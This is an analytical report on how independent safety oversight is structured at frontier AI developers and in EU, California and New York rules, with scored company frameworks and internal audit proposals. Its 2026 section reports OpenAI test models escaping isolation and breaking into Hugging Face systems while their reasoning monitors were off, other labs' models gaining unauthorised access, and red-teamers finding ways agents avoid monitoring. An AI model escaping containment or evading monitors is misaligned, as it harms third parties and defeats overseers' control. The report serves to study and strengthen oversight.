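The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about risks. The company can't remove this person without the management body's prior approval.

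Article 41 protects the head of compliance from dismissal by a product manager, much as the OCC's standards protect a chief risk executive. But it doesn't give the board control over the compliance head's pay, and a management body can include the executives who run the platform. Its requirement of "sufficient" resources is also hard to test.

The company measures its own risks. The compliance function checks that the company has identified those risks properly and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and an outside firm audits the company every year. The company chooses and pays that firm, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, but it lets the same firm audit a company for ten years in a row, while Gujarat's old system allowed only three.

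The Digital Services Act already requires Google and Meta to have an independent compliance function for services such as YouTube and Instagram. That function checks that the services comply with the Act and does not decide whether a new AI model is safe to release. Still, neither company can plausibly argue that an independent control function is impossible in a large technology business.

### The European code of practice

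The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with building weapons. It doesn't specify who inside the company should do this work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary but gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the act.

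The safety and security chapter of the code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners manage risks, and checking how they do it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development |
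| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Assurance | Reporting to the board on whether the process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model. The AI rules come closest to defining independence when they bar the monitoring executive from also running research or product development. That definition is weak by the OCC's standards because it doesn't specify who appoints, pays and dismisses the executive, so a chief risk officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive would qualify. A developer may also choose a different arrangement if it suits the company's structure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers keep discretion over how to source and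 structure the assurance.

The code is more specific about resources than the bank standards or Article 41. It lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a shortage of computing power. But the code requires only "appropriate" amounts, so a developer could give a safety team very little and argue that this was appropriate.

The code leaves much of the measurement to the developer, including defining the levels of risk it will accept. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but developers could come to rely on it routinely.

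The code also treats protection from retaliation as part of a healthy risk culture. The protection covers workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and the code's examples of retaliation include negative performance evaluations as well as dismissal. The inclusion of evaluations is useful because Boeing's checkers reported pressure through appraisals and salaries.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can fine them for breaking the act, but not for breaking the code. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the act another way.

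### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and ensures that it follows its own procedures.

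SB 53 doesn't require a risk officer, a board committee or an internal audit team. A developer could apparently comply by publishing a framework in which the chief executive makes every decision, as long as the company actually worked that way. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. As a side effect, a company that promises an independent review before every release is more exposed to fines than one that promises only to "consider" it.

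SB 53 also gives enforcers some direct protection, because its rules against retaliation apply specifically to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must let these employees report dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. A safety tester can therefore reach the board without going through the head of product, though the law doesn't require the directors to act on the report.

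New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new state office to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish their arrangements but does not require those arrangements to be independent. The conditions that two state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring go further, but they apply only to OpenAI.

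| Rule | Authority | Measurement | Resources | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC heightened standards | Board approves the risk chief's appointment, removal and pay | Risk unit makes its own assessments | Risk unit must keep enough staff | In force, with a proposal to cover fewer banks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Head reports to the management body, which must approve removal | Company assesses its risks and an outside firm audits | "Sufficient" | In force for platforms |
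| EU code of practice | Monitoring executive doesn't run research or product | Company sets its thresholds and uses outside evaluators, with exceptions | Staff, money, information and computing power | Voluntary, but the act behind it is enforceable |
| SB 53 | Company describes its own arrangements | Company describes its own thresholds | No requirement | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | No requirement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

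### How the companies' frameworks score

American state law relies on what developers publish, so the content of their frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that didn't mention a practice got 0% for it, a moderately detailed commitment got 50%, and an exemplary one got 100%. Statements that a company "may" do something scored lower than statements that it "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

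Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results for independent oversight were particularly uneven.

| Practice | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or below |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at 0% |
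| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Two at 25%, two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | None | All twelve at 0% |

OpenAI scored well on board oversight because a board committee can demand information and the board can reverse management's decisions. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. But Naver scored only 10% overall, so a powerful committee there would have few defined thresholds or tests to work with.

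A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The gap was smaller for each of the other three groups of criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that to improve governance, companies may mainly need to adopt existing practices, since banks and airlines have long known how to run a risk committee. Nobody has a comparably mature way to measure a model's dangers. This explanation is plausible, although a good governance section may also be easier to write than a good test.

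The scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. Meta and NVIDIA both got 0% for internal audit, but *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found from the companies' filings with American regulators that both seem to have internal audit teams. The zeros therefore don't show that the companies have no auditors, though those teams may never look at a model. A score could also overstate what a company does. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

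SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that got the highest score on several governance criteria. The study discloses this. The scores may still be right, since SaferAI may have given G42 good advice, but an outsider would have been a better judge.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Even a framework that looks strict can let the same executives judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, accept the remaining risk and rewrite the threshold. Companies revise their frameworks often, so any description of these roles needs a date.

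In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and the risk that would remain after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can overturn it. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, which go through the same process. The board therefore has formal authority over management, while the group that works most directly with the evidence can only advise.

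In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer also approved training and release decisions, oversaw how the policy was carried out and was supposed to ensure the policy had enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether this role belonged to the first line or the second. An officer who both approves a release and monitors compliance with the release rules is partly checking their own work. Staff could report the officer's breaches to the board, which partly made up for this.

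Anthropic's board had to approve changes to that policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and explained its reasons at length. So a process more independent than most developers describe still produced a weaker constraint on the company. Independent approval makes it harder for management to drop a rule quietly, but it doesn't prevent the change if the board agrees with management.

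Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, but version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and an outsider can't judge how independent an unnamed body is. Version 3.0 also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 says a leadership team makes decisions. Its most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model may not meet it if a rival has already released something as dangerous.

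The clearest example of a moving threshold comes from xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, released in August, left those thresholds out. There may have been good technical reasons, but xAI didn't publish any, so an outsider can't distinguish the change from circumvention.

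SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework. That would at least have required xAI to explain its change, but not to get the agreement of anyone outside its management.

### Proposals for internal audit

Internal audit could give a company's board its own source of information about whether the company follows its framework. In 2023, Schuett proposed that AI developers set up a conventional internal audit team, which answers to the board and not to management. He cites a survey of 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society in which 86% agreed.

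His main argument is that boards may get unreliable information about risk. Most directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may play down a model's dangers if releasing it would help their careers. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor would tell it how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method. Whistleblowers who don't trust their managers but don't want to send secrets outside the company could also go to the audit team.

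Schuett would start with a chief auditor and two full-time staff. Each investigation might take two to four weeks. The auditors could repeat a risk calculation, hire outsiders to attack a safeguard, or ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone notices. These methods matter more than having the auditors report to the board, which Wells Fargo's auditors already did.

Gomez and colleagues look at what such a team would examine and how often. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs rare expertise and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, is easier because auditors have done similar work in other industries for years. Auditing governance, including who approved a release and who overrode an objection, is the cheapest, but it can miss failures in practice. The credit agency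 Equifax had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, but it failed to fix a known flaw that hackers then used.

The pace of AI releases is a serious problem for auditors. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would cover three or four releases. A rapid review is less thorough and takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Auditors could probably check the release process every year and keep rapid reviews for incidents and surprising jumps in capability.

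### In-house or outsourced

In-house auditors learn how the company works in practice and can review confidential information without it leaving the company. But few people know both auditing and advanced AI. If a developer recruits auditors from its safety team, they may audit controls they helped to design, so they would need a waiting period before starting. Outsiders may also doubt a favourable report by the company's own employees.

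An outside firm can start quickly and has experience from other companies. But it knows less about the developer's systems, and it needs sensitive information that the developer may not want to share. If it also sells the developer consulting, it has a reason to keep the client happy. The developer can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

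Gomez and colleagues favour the shared arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company plans the work and brings in specialists. They think it best balances independence, expertise and the protection of secrets, although it takes more coordination. That seems right if the chief auditor chooses the specialists and pays them from a budget the board controls, because the product team then has little to offer them for a favourable audit.

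Review by outside specialists is less convincing if they can't see the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it relied mostly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but leaves Anthropic in control of the facts METR relies on. A better compromise would be for in-house auditors to check a sample of the answers against the original records and report their findings to the specialists.

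### Objections to internal audit

One objection to audits is that they could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have added weeks or months. He would welcome such a delay, and argues that rushed releases can hurt the company too. A developer racing against several others may disagree, especially if none of them has auditors. Auditing the process between releases would cause less delay than auditing each model.

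The evidence that internal audit works is also limited. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other industries and don't test the benefits he expects at AI developers. The link may also exist because companies that set up good audit teams were better run to begin with. Cost is a weaker objection, since three salaries are trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

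Schuett also doubts that false reassurance would be a major problem, because he thinks nobody at these companies would treat internal audit as a complete solution. Wells Fargo is a reason to worry more than he does, because an "Effective" rating like the one its auditors gave can lead a busy director to stop asking questions.

Internal audit can be only as independent as the board it reports to. If a founder controls enough votes to replace the directors, the chief auditor ultimately reports to the person whose decisions most need checking. The auditor may still give the founder useful information, but this arrangement won't restrain a founder who doesn't want to hear it.

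## How separation held up at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether a separate board can restrain an AI developer. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. In October 2025 two state attorneys general secured a promise that the nonprofit's board would keep a safety committee able to stop releases. A trial, a serious security incident and several public disputes have since shown a fair amount about how the arrangement works.

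### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit in Delaware, where the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case, that is everyone. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Under pressure from attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, it left the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which has a public mission as well as shareholders.

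Bonta's office had investigated for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return for Jennings not objecting. The promises that bear most on enforcement are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
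- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can observe its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

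The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

These terms are stronger than the OCC's standards for banks, which don't let a risk unit stop a product. OpenAI's committee can stop a release even if the company's own rules permit it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, written before the agreement, only lets the committee oversee management's decisions.

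### How the committee has used its powers

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times. He said he had met no pushback.

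The committee's delays are good evidence that an enforcer outside management can slow a launch at an AI developer, which is more than Wells Fargo's Chief Risk Officer could do. But it isn't public which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the attorneys general set their conditions. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee's judgement, or that the delays did the business little harm.

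The evidence on resources is less encouraging. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a grantmaking one, and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This isn't very reassuring, but he was answering a question about safety research, so it doesn't show that he thinks the nonprofit has no oversight role.

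A part-time committee without staff would depend on the company for nearly everything it knew, much as Wells Fargo's Risk Committee did when it heard about 230 dismissals. OpenAI's committee may have staff, but there is no public evidence that it does, and the agreement under which the company supports the nonprofit is secret. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people work for the committee.

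According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. If the committee and the company disagreed about a very profitable release, most of the nonprofit directors who might have to defend the committee would also have duties to the company. Two of the nine, who joined in July 2026, run businesses that OpenAI's website profiles as customers. These ties could lead to capture, although nobody has shown that they influenced a decision.

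The second nonprofit-only director is Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, so he has technical knowledge that most directors lack. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, so he presumably gives the committee only part of his time. At the centre, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

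Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he doesn't sound captured by OpenAI. He also advised people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and it is fair to judge his own committee the same way.

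| Condition | What is public |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay, but the contract that gives the committee its approval right is secret |
| The chair isn't a director of the company | Met |
| A second nonprofit-only director within a year | Met in September 2026 |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No sign of oversight staff as of September 2026 |
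| A yearly public report | None by early September 2026, with the first due soon after, and apparently no news coverage of one since |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

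OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents' work. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had also left off many of the safeguards it applies to the models it sells. A good reason to leave safeguards off in a test is that a filter can hide what a model can do, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm.

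OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be a little generous, since the company had by then studied the incident and improved its monitors. Even so, a check that OpenAI already had might have prevented the worst of the damage if it had been running.

People at OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff fixed what they had found and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

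The safety committee's power to halt releases had no effect here because the models were still in testing. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but part-time directors can't supervise a test over a weekend. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the directors about the earlier warnings.

The models circumvented the isolation, but the monitoring gap looks more like an error. The monitor failed Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that it is always invoked. OpenAI said afterwards that it would devote much more computing power to monitoring, so a shortage of computing power may have contributed, but nobody has shown that this is why the monitors were off. There is no evidence of capture. Giving the monitoring team a different boss would have helped only if the new boss had insisted on monitoring every evaluation.

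The failure did not depend on OpenAI's unusual structure either. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after their developers accidentally left them in environments that weren't isolated. It calls OpenAI's incident the most serious.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved security. By late August, it required monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It was also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that it had been uncertain who had the authority to stop one.

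The most useful change may be the rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, responders let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule requires them to have a reason to let it continue, which is also what the Columbia investigators wanted from NASA's managers.

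Two outside researchers then spent three weeks looking for gaps in the version of the monitoring that OpenAI was using on 21 July. They came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from October 2026, reported that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways and that reinforcement learning runs weren't monitored when testing began. The exercise resembled the back-checks in Gujarat and worked for a similar reason: the testers examined the system itself rather than a description of it.

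METR and Redwood had less freedom when they investigated the incident. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation, provided data on only one week of the agents' activity and limited other access. The investigators were independent in authority, since OpenAI couldn't dismiss them from their jobs, but if the report is right, OpenAI had a large influence on what they could find by restricting their information.

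OpenAI's written commitments moved in the other direction, at least before the incident. In May 2026 it published a second framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice, while keeping the older Preparedness Framework in effect. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework weaker. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, so it would have had little bearing on a failure during internal tests. It allows but does not require the company to seek outside input, and it omits the older commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. Breaking the new framework exposes OpenAI to penalties in California.

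OpenAI may have written the second framework to avoid being held to the first, which would be mild circumvention. It could equally have been acting out of ordinary legal caution, since SB 53 gives every developer a reason to promise less in the document the state enforces.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the models escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company has research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all report to its head of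 safety, Saachi Jain.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

The reorganisation may improve testing by placing specialists with other experts in hacking or biology, and a single head of safety can still put the results together. But Constantin worries that no team now has an overall view of the risks, and the teams responsible for two separate subjects could each miss a danger that combines them. Spreading enforcers across other teams also makes it harder to detect when they are deprived of resources, as it did when OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team.

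This evidence isn't enough to classify the episode as starvation or capture. It was starvation if the hours spent on each model's risk assessment fell after July, and capture if the staff now answer to people whose products they assess. OpenAI says they all report to the head of safety, which counts against capture. Figures for the months before and after the change would settle most of the argument, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

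### The three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

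OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't made the details public.

The three gave their own account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it but they hadn't finished doing so. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting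 safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

The public evidence doesn't show whether this was capture by punishment or ordinary discipline. If the three are right, management removed enforcers for being too candid with an outside investigator. OpenAI's account is also plausible, because safety staff handle some of the company's most sensitive information and have to follow its confidentiality rules. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that product managers were getting rid of their critics, although the head of safety is also part of management.

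The dismissals could weaken enforcement whichever account is true. The three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up. A tester who isn't sure what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible, which would make METR's next report worse. In the worked example, this reduces w, a supervisor's gain from honest reporting.

OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing confidential material by having Kolter and Christiano, who aren't on the company's board, examine the evidence and state whether it supports the dismissals. Their conclusion would carry more weight than management's, and the review would show staff that someone outside management can examine such a case.

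### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names the first four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

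GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, had already recommended that such a programme include continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a disagreement. The pilot is much smaller, as the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show.

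| | GovAI's recommendation | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks | Four months |
| Public reports | At least quarterly | One | Two |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is important because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one.

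Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so an employee with a serious worry might well prefer to say nothing.

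OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. A company that has recently had a serious security failure also has good reason to screen visitors and protect its source code. A short pilot may reveal problems that would be hard to fix in a permanent programme.

The terms give the assessors some real protection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce controls its report's conclusions and will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless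 the company formally confirms it or the assessors establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

These disclosure rights don't stop an organization from denying its overseers the resources they need, but they make the denial visible, which was the hard part at NASA and in OpenAI's Superalignment team. If readers learn, for example, that OpenAI refused six out of ten requests, they can judge how far to trust the report.

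The safety committee may gain the most from the pilot, because Transluce will send it the complete, unredacted findings and can take disagreements to it directly. The committee will then have evidence about OpenAI's models that management hasn't edited. Wells Fargo's board needed similarly unedited evidence in 2015. The committee could make better use of the evidence if it had staff with time to study it and ask for more.

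The four assessors also differ in how independent their work is. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access, so it has considerable independence in its measurements. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but it makes Goodfire more of an adviser than an enforcer.

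None of the four can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot began that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Transluce's access does not begin until December 2026, so it is too early to know whether any finding will change a decision.

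### Anthropic's trust and its delay

Anthropic placed a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, above its board. The company wrote in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in it and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Choosing directors also works more slowly than halting a release. It is more like the OpenAI nonprofit's right to appoint that company's board than the OpenAI safety committee's authority to stop a release.

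In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, even though the trust had a right to be consulted on the scaling policy. The trustees may have agreed that the commitment was a mistake, so dropping it isn't good evidence of capture.

For day-to-day oversight, Anthropic relies on its Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer. A founder can probably stop things that a newly hired risk officer couldn't, and Kaplan understands the models. But the European code of practice calls for an executive who doesn't also run research to do the monitoring, for the reasons Wells Fargo discovered. Someone with a large stake in the science and the company has a lot to lose from an adverse finding.

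Outside reviews make up for some of this, although METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report had to rely mostly on the company's own answers. NPR describes a more recent outside assessment, from November 2026, of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. The published findings worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. Anthropic had given the reviewer access, and a reviewer captured by the company would probably have written a more reassuring report.

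Later that month, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The timing might suggest that outside scrutiny had an effect, but it could easily be a coincidence.

Anthropic's management held back its own model without any separate enforcer publicly forcing it to, which complicates the argument for separation. OpenAI's management also paused training in the summer. Kolter's two requests are the only known cases in which OpenAI's separate committee formally asked for a delay. Managers who care about safety can evidently act on it, and faster than a part-time committee can. If such restraint were common and reliable, separate enforcers would add little.

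But Anthropic's managers also decide when the delay ends. They judge whether security and alignment have improved enough, and they would bear much of the loss from waiting longer. A competitor's release in January could change their minds, and no outsider would need to agree. OpenAI's pause shows how quickly such decisions can change. On 26 August the company wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and according to Not For Private Gain it restarted the run two days later. OpenAI may have finished the necessary work by then, but outsiders have to take that on trust because the people who wanted to resume training also decided that it was safe.

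The delay was a decision by an integrated enforcer that happened to favour caution, not a failure through capture, starvation or circumvention. A better test of Anthropic's arrangements would be a case where the trust or an outside reviewer wanted to wait and management wanted to go ahead.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares its structure with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, beginning with each developer's promise to benefit humanity. Anthropic's promise comes from its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI's comes from its charter, which the attorneys general made the company adopt. Google DeepMind's comes from the "About" page of its website, which Google could easily rewrite.

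Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the people who decide on releases, so outsiders can't judge whether they have been captured, starved of resources or circumvented.
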